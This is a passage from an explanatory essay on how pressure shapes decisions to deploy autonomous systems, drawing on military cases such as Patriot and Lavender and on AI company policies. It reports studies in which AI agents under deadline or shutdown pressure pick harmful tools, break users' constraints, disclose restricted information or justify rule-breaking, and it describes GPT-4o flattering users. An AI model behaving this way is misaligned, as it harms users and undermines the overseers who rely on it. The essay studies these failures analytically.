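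### Experiments that put the AI agent under pressure

Researchers have also tested whether pressure makes the AI agent itself behave less safely. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026), pressure consists of messages about deadlines or scarce resources, or of obstacles that make a task hard to finish within the rules. Jiang and Tang stress that they are not describing a psychological state.

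*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task and two simulated tools for completing it. One was safe, while the other was harmful and came with an explicit warning about its consequences. The safe tool always returned an error, so the model had to choose between failing at the task and using the harmful tool. The benchmark then applied six kinds of pressure at rising intensity, including lack of time, financial loss and threats to the model's continued operation. The 5,874 test cases covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and models that copy themselves.

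All four models that the researchers highlighted chose the harmful tool more readily under high pressure than with none. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score under pressure, at 79.0 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest of the four. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names but kept the warnings, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. These models are now well behind the leading ones, so the scores don't indicate how current models would behave. The test was also extreme because the safe tool never worked, though real software does fail repeatedly.

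In a preliminary experiment, Jiang and Tang applied milder pressure by asking agents to plan trips that took more than 50 steps, or by adding occasional faults to the agents' tools. Both changes led the agents to break more rules, particularly users' explicit requirements such as a budget. This may have little to do with pressure, because a model can lose track of a requirement in a long task. Jiang and Tang's main tests created direct conflicts, such as a ban on flights combined with a deadline that only a flight could meet, and in some tests the only correct answer was to refuse. They report that agents gave up safety to complete the task, and that models with more advanced reasoning did so faster because they constructed justifications for breaking the rule.

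*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a setting closer to a workplace. It gave six models 210 tasks under 16 sets of conditions, varying the supervisor's messages, the behaviour of fellow agents, and the agent's stored memories of earlier work. An adverse supervisor demanded immediate progress before checks were complete, adverse colleagues treated shortcuts as normal, and adverse memories contained resentment or examples of acting first and checking later. Agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5 per cent of cases when none of these influences was adverse. The rate rose to 60.1 per cent with two adverse influences but was lower, at 50.3 per cent, with all three.

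An adverse supervisor in Workerville could also directly ask the agent to release restricted material or carry out a risky operation. Some of the increase may come from agents obeying improper orders rather than from urgency. The result could be the same for an organisation, since a hurried manager might give such an order. But the remedies differ, because an agent that obeys improper orders needs limits on what a manager can authorise, while one that cuts corners to meet a deadline might behave better with more time.

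If pressure affects both the agent and its supervisor, the risks multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes a dangerous action in 1 per cent of tasks and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of those actions, so that one gets through in 0.2 per cent of tasks. If a deadline triples the agent's rate to 3 per cent and the supervisor then catches only 40 per cent, one gets through in 1.8 per cent of tasks, nine times as often. A company that had tested its agent and its supervisors separately under calm conditions would not have found this increase.

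Jiang and Tang explored a possible remedy called pressure isolation, which separates the agent's decisions from signals of pressure. They regard this work as preliminary. A company could try something similar with its staff by not telling reviewers which changes are late, though reviewers would still feel pressure if they had too many to review.

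## How armed forces decide to field autonomous systems

Armed forces have supervised near-autonomous weapons for decades, under conditions that civilian organisations rarely face. Delaying a weapon for more tests can lead to the deaths of soldiers it would have protected, because the enemy may attack before the tests are over. The enemy also looks for situations that the weapon handles badly, so past success against missiles is weak evidence of how well it will stop future ones.

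Military secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a decision to field an autonomous system or learn from its results. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB published how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian at each moment. By contrast, the full report of an official review of the Patriot missile system's accidents is secret, and the public summary contains only three pages of findings. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, complains of "minimal transparency" about the military's growing use of AI.

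### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an air-defence system that the US Army has used since 1984. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Although switching to automatic mode only requires turning a switch, it is a deployment decision because it removes a human check.

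During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar. A second shooting, on 2 April, killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 (The Register, 2004). Thousands of flights passed without incident between these accidents and others like them.

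The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. But the board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Poor communications also left some Patriot batteries without complete information about what was in the air. The board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training of operators to trust its software. Both suited a heavy missile attack but not the conditions in Iraq.

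Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Because there were only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, these two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the American units' 11 engagements. In battles with 1,000 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties each, the same error rate per sortie would lead to one such mistake in about 20 battles. Trust in the software could therefore be reasonable in one war and disastrous in another, even if the software were equally accurate in both.

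### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

An engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory had warned of the danger in 1992. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost any mistake by the defence would matter less than letting a warhead through. Patriot had to work lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army's first instructions were not to use its automatic mode.

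In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to direct each step of the defence. Some crews reported nearly hitting friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one, and the Army came home proud of the system. Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automation and urged caution, without success. The Army then gave its crews less training and filled them with less experienced people.

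*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's software confusing one kind of target with another. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and the Army did not cover it in operators' training. Crews learned fixed drills and a habit of "trusting the system without question". The Army's own inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing also acknowledged that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to track aircraft.

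Hawley has an interest in showing that his warning was right, and his reports of near misses in 1991 are anecdotal. But his paper predates the shootings by 11 years, and the Defense Science Board independently criticised the same training. As with the shuttle's O-rings, people had seen the fault in tests and took a run of successes as a reason to accept it. Hawley says the Army also reached this position gradually, as it kept adding automation to meet new threats.

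### What changed and what recurred

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, interference between radars made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit White's aircraft.

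The new safeguard had failed because it worked only if the officer remembered which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a similar dispute over the destroyer *USS John McCain*, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

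After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order largely ended Patriot's role in the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

The Army later added checks to the decision to fire and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley considers automatic defence necessary against a mass missile attack, but he objects to counting a person at the controls as human control when that person lacks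 the training to intervene.

### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and launched seven projects, each due to give a first demonstration within six months. One of them develops AI agents for tasks ranging from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack.

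Several of Hegseth's instructions make delay costly for the people who decide.

| Instruction | Consequence for someone who wants more time |
|---|---|
| The Department's AI office reports the speed of deployment to senior officials every month | They learn of a delay within weeks |
| Funding depends mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact" | A little-used system may lose its money |
| New models should be in service within 30 days of public release, and this is a primary criterion for buying them | A supplier that needs longer is at a disadvantage |
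| Budget officials review exercises that make no meaningful use of AI | Leaving AI out may cost a commander resources |
| Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify it within seven days | Refusing takes a written case |

Mission impact is a better measure than usage alone, which Amazon employees inflated with pointless tasks. A careful official could count mistakes against a system's impact. But in his public text, Hegseth asks for speed and usage without asking for a count of errors, near misses or civilian deaths.

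Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers" that slow experimentation and fielding, and listed test and evaluation among the places to look for them. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in a statute. Hegseth said in a speech that the Department now treats such barriers as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

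### Is slowness the greater risk?

Hegseth's justification is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He appears to argue that military AI is a race, that the side that adopts and learns fastest will win, and that losing would do more harm than the mistakes of imperfect systems. On this view, officials should remove internal rules that slow adoption where the law allows.

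No AI system is perfectly aligned, so an army that waited for one that was would never field anything. In practice, officials usually have to decide whether another month of testing is worth the delay, not whether to wait for perfection or use a system immediately. The answer varies from one system to another.

In an invented example, an automated air defence system would save 40 lives if an attack came in the next month. If fielded without further testing, it has a 1 per cent chance of shooting down a friendly transport aircraft with 200 people aboard, an expected loss of two lives. If the chance of an attack that month is 50 per cent, waiting would lose 20 lives on average, and the army should field the system now. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, waiting would lose 0.2 lives on average, and the army should finish the tests. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and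 an official who did so would field the system now in both cases.

The assumption soon became true for some systems. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in its operation against Iran. But the instruction also covers systems for which no attack is imminent.

The race with rivals is a weaker reason for haste than it seems. Hegseth wrote that the United States already has a lead. If so, a month's delay need not put it behind. If both sides drop a month of tests to keep up with each other, neither gains an advantage and both field riskier systems. The Department answers that it cannot control what its rivals do. Its chief AI officer rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development, saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil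 saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is a reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't show which tests the United States can safely drop.

Armed forces can also field a system quickly but be slow to learn from it. The Army used Patriot's automatic mode for 12 years without learning from its own tests. Two accidents then led the Air Force to take the system out of use in the middle of a war, a loss of capability that a policy of speed should avoid.

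Hegseth's strongest point is that some of the rules waste time. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's study of how the services buy AI, found that approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or more. If the Air Force has certified a model that predicts engine faults and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships, the Navy's testers start again and need not read the Air Force's evidence. Courtney describes the Barrier Removal Board as reactive because it deals with obstacles one at a time. He proposes agreed standards of evidence and a permanent route for certifying models across the services, which would save time without abandoning the tests.

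The Department's supporters see the Board as a check on a bureaucracy that can otherwise block anything. An article from the Hudson Institute blames the Pentagon's slowness on thousands of internal rules and praises the Board's power to override them. Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, described plans to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. If officials follow these plans, they would correct the memorandum's main weakness.

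### Who can waive a safeguard

Hegseth's order that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" removes suppliers' own restrictions. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that it reverses the burden of proof. Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, quotes her as saying that oversight, including rights to audit and test a system, then "becomes something the government must justify adding". Thiokol's engineers faced a similar reversal when they had to prove that *Challenger* was not ready to fly.

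Tillipman also notes that Hegseth's memorandum does not mention compensating controls, which are protections that replace a waived rule. For example, a Department manual requires testers to use data that the contractor did not use to train the model, since a model can do well on examples it has already seen. The Board could presumably waive this rule because it is in a manual. It might then require a closely supervised trial instead, but the memorandum does not require this.

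The Board's independence is doubtful too. Hegseth told Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set it up. Michael also receives the monthly reports on the projects' speed, so the official responsible for speed influences which safeguards are set aside for it. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a review by Congress's audit agency reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

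Congress has set some limits that the Board cannot waive. The defence act for 2026 requires a team to write standards for the testing, security and ethical use of AI models. LawAI, a legal research institute, also lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the act's notable provisions.

The Department does not appear to have published any of the Board's decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Board has mostly removed unnecessary paperwork or important tests. Civilian agencies, by contrast, must publish a summary of each waiver of their AI safeguards.

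In early 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A week later, the chief information officer allowed exemptions for critical work with no alternative, provided the unit submitted a comprehensive plan to reduce the risk, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026). The January memorandum sets no such condition for waiving a test.

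The ban also shows how hard it can be to withdraw a system once people depend on it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the government would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying it until a replacement was ready. Testing is therefore more useful before deployment than after it, when an unfavourable result may come too late to affect whether the system is used.

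### The Navy's strategy and GenAI.mil

Later in 2026, the Navy adopted Hegseth's claim about slowness as part of its own strategy. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the Navy's main measure is the average time between collecting new data and acting on it. It wants warships to carry language models and AI agents that can work when the enemy has cut communications. Nobody ashore could then notice a fault or switch the system off, so the crew would need the skill to do it themselves.

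An "AI War Council" will approve changes to the Navy's deployment rules in advance, for use in wartime. This could be safer than improvising, because officers can consider the risks before they are under attack. But it could also commit the Navy to a decision about conditions nobody has yet seen. The timetable is a clearer problem, because many of the measures are due by December 2026, while the Navy does not expect to double its number of qualified AI and data engineers until September 2029.

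The Department's most visible success is GenAI.mil, a website that gives its three million staff access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 and had more than a million users two months later (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). By the end of June it had 1.7 million users, who had built more than 100,000 AI agents (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Graham reports over two million users in a single week in September.

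The Decoder reports 1.5 million daily users in June, up from 80,000 at launch. But Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, cites Michael as giving similar figures for the Department's total AI users in May and a year earlier. Smith's version is more plausible, since it is unlikely that nearly all of the site's 1.7 million users opened it every day.

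Many people use the site for memos, slides and award nominations, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some doubt it can do much more. Officials have also used it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). An error in one of these reports could mislead the people who oversee the Department, which is more serious than an easily corrected error in a slide.

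The Department is also testing AI agents on parts of the process that approves software for its networks. Edwards quotes its chief AI officer saying that AI could do many of the "compliance tasks" that people now do by hand. That could shorten the delays Courtney describes. But like the software company where AI began to review code, the Department is responding to pressure to deploy faster by giving AI a part in deciding what is safe to deploy.

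### The allegations about Lavender

Some of the most serious allegations about pressure and military AI concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site *Local Call* published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

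According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right in about 90 per cent of cases. It then allowed staff to rely on the system's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that it was a man. Another described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets.

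If these accounts are accurate, the army measured the error rate and accepted it. A 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of them, though not everyone it marked was attacked. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve 180 an hour, but would have no time to find out which were mistakes.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

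The officers and the army agree that a computer system combined information about suspected militants and that people made the final decision, but they disagree about how much those people relied on the system. Outsiders cannot verify the sample, the error rate, the length of the reviews or the number of people who died because of a wrong entry. The officers' accounts support one another on several points, but the journalists chose whom to interview, and six people may not represent the whole army. The army's denial is not conclusive either, because officers under pressure may spend 20 seconds on a check that the rules require them to do properly. If the army recorded when analysts opened and approved each name, those records could show how long the reviews took.

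## How AI companies decide to release and run their own models

A company that develops frontier AI models writes its own safety policy, does most of the testing itself, and decides whether the results are good enough, whereas an army can test a supplier's claims before it fields a weapon. The company does this while competing with a few others in the same position. A simple mathematical model shows how such competition could make a disaster likely even though every competitor wants to avoid one.

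### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

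A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough to make up for the largest possible gap in capability if μ is 1, but only a quarter of the largest gap if μ is 4.

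Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

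se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, all the teams take full precautions.

For example, two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 might both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one cuts its level to 0.79, its better chance of winning adds about 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to its expected payoff, while the added danger subtracts 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut would be equal. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but the winner now causes a disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is therefore 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions.

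A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, s, depends instead on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so its chance of success would be at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e), where e is its enmity towards the leader. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level. A leader only 0.2 ahead of a rival with full enmity (e = 1) sets its safety at 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

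These are the formulas for the case where μ is too small for any team to take full precautions:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] |

With separate formulas for larger values of μ, the model gives these chances of disaster:

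| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. So does a higher μ, the importance of capability, because teams then gain less by cutting precautions. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At e = 1 and μ = 10, for example, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut precautions and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

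The most surprising result is that the race is safest when the teams know nobody's capabilities, not even their own. If each team knows only its own, the reckless teams are weak ones, and they can win only if all the others are weak too. If they know everyone's, one close rival is enough to make the leader reckless. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that secrecy could therefore help in some races, but that it could also make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement. They prefer measures that reduce enmity or the number of teams, such as joint projects and mergers.

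### How well the model fits today's companies

In the model, companies race only once, and the winner's AI either succeeds or causes a disaster for everyone. Real companies release one model after another, and can often withdraw a bad one and learn from it. Customers, regulators and employees can also punish a careless company. For example, a company whose AI agent deletes customers' files will soon lose customers. Taking precautions therefore does not always put a company at a disadvantage.

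In the model, each team also knows exactly how much risk it is taking, but no real company knows how likely its next AI system is to cause a disaster, and that uncertainty leaves room for wishful thinking. The teams in the model resemble the "amoral calculators" whom Vaughan rejected as an explanation of *Challenger*, since they accept a known danger because they gain from it.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified, and suggest that a fuller version could let enmity differ between pairs of teams, make information about capabilities uncertain, or follow the race over time. The model shows that a race can be dangerous even if nobody in it is malicious or stupid, but it does not estimate the risk from any real company.

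Today's companies are probably closest to the case where everyone's capability is public, because they can try each other's released systems and compare test scores. In that case, the model predicts that companies will be most careful when one has a long lead and least careful when the leaders are close together. The model leaves out what would happen if companies could also check each other's precautions. A company that cuts back on safety because it fears a reckless rival might stop if it could see that the rival was being careful.

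### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Many of them asked it for deeply personal advice, which the company later said had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

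OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

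Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users, and had experts talk to the model. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

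People in the user trial seemed to like the update, but this was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of rating it had used to train the model. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in such a trial. The trial could show that the training had worked as intended, but not whether the update was good for users.

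Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's subjective impressions. It chose to launch, and a week later described this as "the wrong call".

Like Thiokol's engineers before the *Challenger* launch, the testers had a reason for doubt but no measurement that proved a fault. OpenAI could have investigated their unease, for instance by testing the model in conversations with distressed or angry people and delaying the update until it had the results.

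The testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they had misgivings about every second update, stopping a launch over any misgiving would block half of all updates. Running a short, specific test in response to each misgiving would delay launches much less.

OpenAI's review mentions no deadline or rival, so this is better evidence of misplaced confidence in user ratings than of pressure. But the review is the company's own account, and because popularity with users is also a commercial goal, managers would have had a reason to prefer the encouraging result even without a competing launch.

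OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the problem, but millions of people may already have used the updated model, and the company published no estimate of how many people the update had harmed.

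Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was an expert's impression and the user trial looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be minor, but it later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. As at Metrorail, a change to an existing system had received less attention than a new system would have.

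### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. It also committed to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards were not strict enough for its models' capabilities. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

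Anthropic called each set of safeguards in the policy an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined the first levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to define them when it knew more about the models that would need them. It also hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help coordinate safeguards that no company could implement alone.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, while security strong enough to stop states from stealing its models became a recommendation for the industry.

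The new policy still includes promises that depend on competitors. Its promises to delay apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. Its promise to match a competitor's better safeguard is not limited to those models.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
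| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless competitor. Likewise, the race model predicts that a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, and that the danger is greatest when the race is close. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

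### Why Anthropic changed its policy

The first of three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Trials like this take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

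The second reason was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, so the coordination Anthropic had hoped for had not happened. The third was that a company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, which described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

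These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

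An invented example shows when a company would make the world less safe by stopping. Suppose three companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is about 14.3 per cent. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 9.8 per cent. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other two to more than about 7.4 per cent. This could happen if the rivals had relied on safety research from the company that stopped, or if money from its customers let them move faster. A company that makes this argument needs evidence for it, because every company could argue the same thing, and none would stop if they all accepted it.

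Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the main purpose was to correct design flaws. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without a pause of possibly several years, or something with much the same effect.

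Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He says he felt the pressure, but he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. He thinks staff can assess a risk more honestly when a bad result doesn't automatically stop the company.

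Karnofsky's account is unusual evidence because an insider is describing pressure on a risk assessment while it is happening, rather than after an accident. It also suggests that a strict rule can weaken the assessment it relies on. Boeing's staff had a similar incentive to avoid describing MCAS in ways that might lead to simulator training. Besides removing the consequence, a company could have an outside assessor decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, so that the people a pause would hurt did not have to make that finding. Karnofsky had an interest in defending a change he had promoted for about a year, although his admission of pressure did not flatter his employer.

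### Criticism of the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He saw a pattern, because many people had made major life decisions on the earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. He quoted Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who had once rebuked a critic for doubting the company's pledge to pause and insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Another critic, Oliver Habryka, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

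Anthropic could revise the old policy at any time, and the 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate. Mowshowitz points out that the new policy goes further, because Anthropic may now cross a threshold first. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could relax if others were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if others are careful or it has a clear lead.

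Not all critics wanted Anthropic to keep the pledge. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted people to hold the company accountable. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the pledge in practice. He mainly worries that Anthropic will use other companies' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead however great the risk. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

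Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also valued that Anthropic will now publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report covering its released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. No other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

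They still expect the loss of the pledge to make an unacceptably risky release more likely. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, because it would have required a sacrifice. A report that describes a high risk and justifies going ahead would attract less attention. Other companies might also adopt the weaker promises without publishing the reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers an exceptionally capable model and its public version omits significant information.

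### What happened to the policy next

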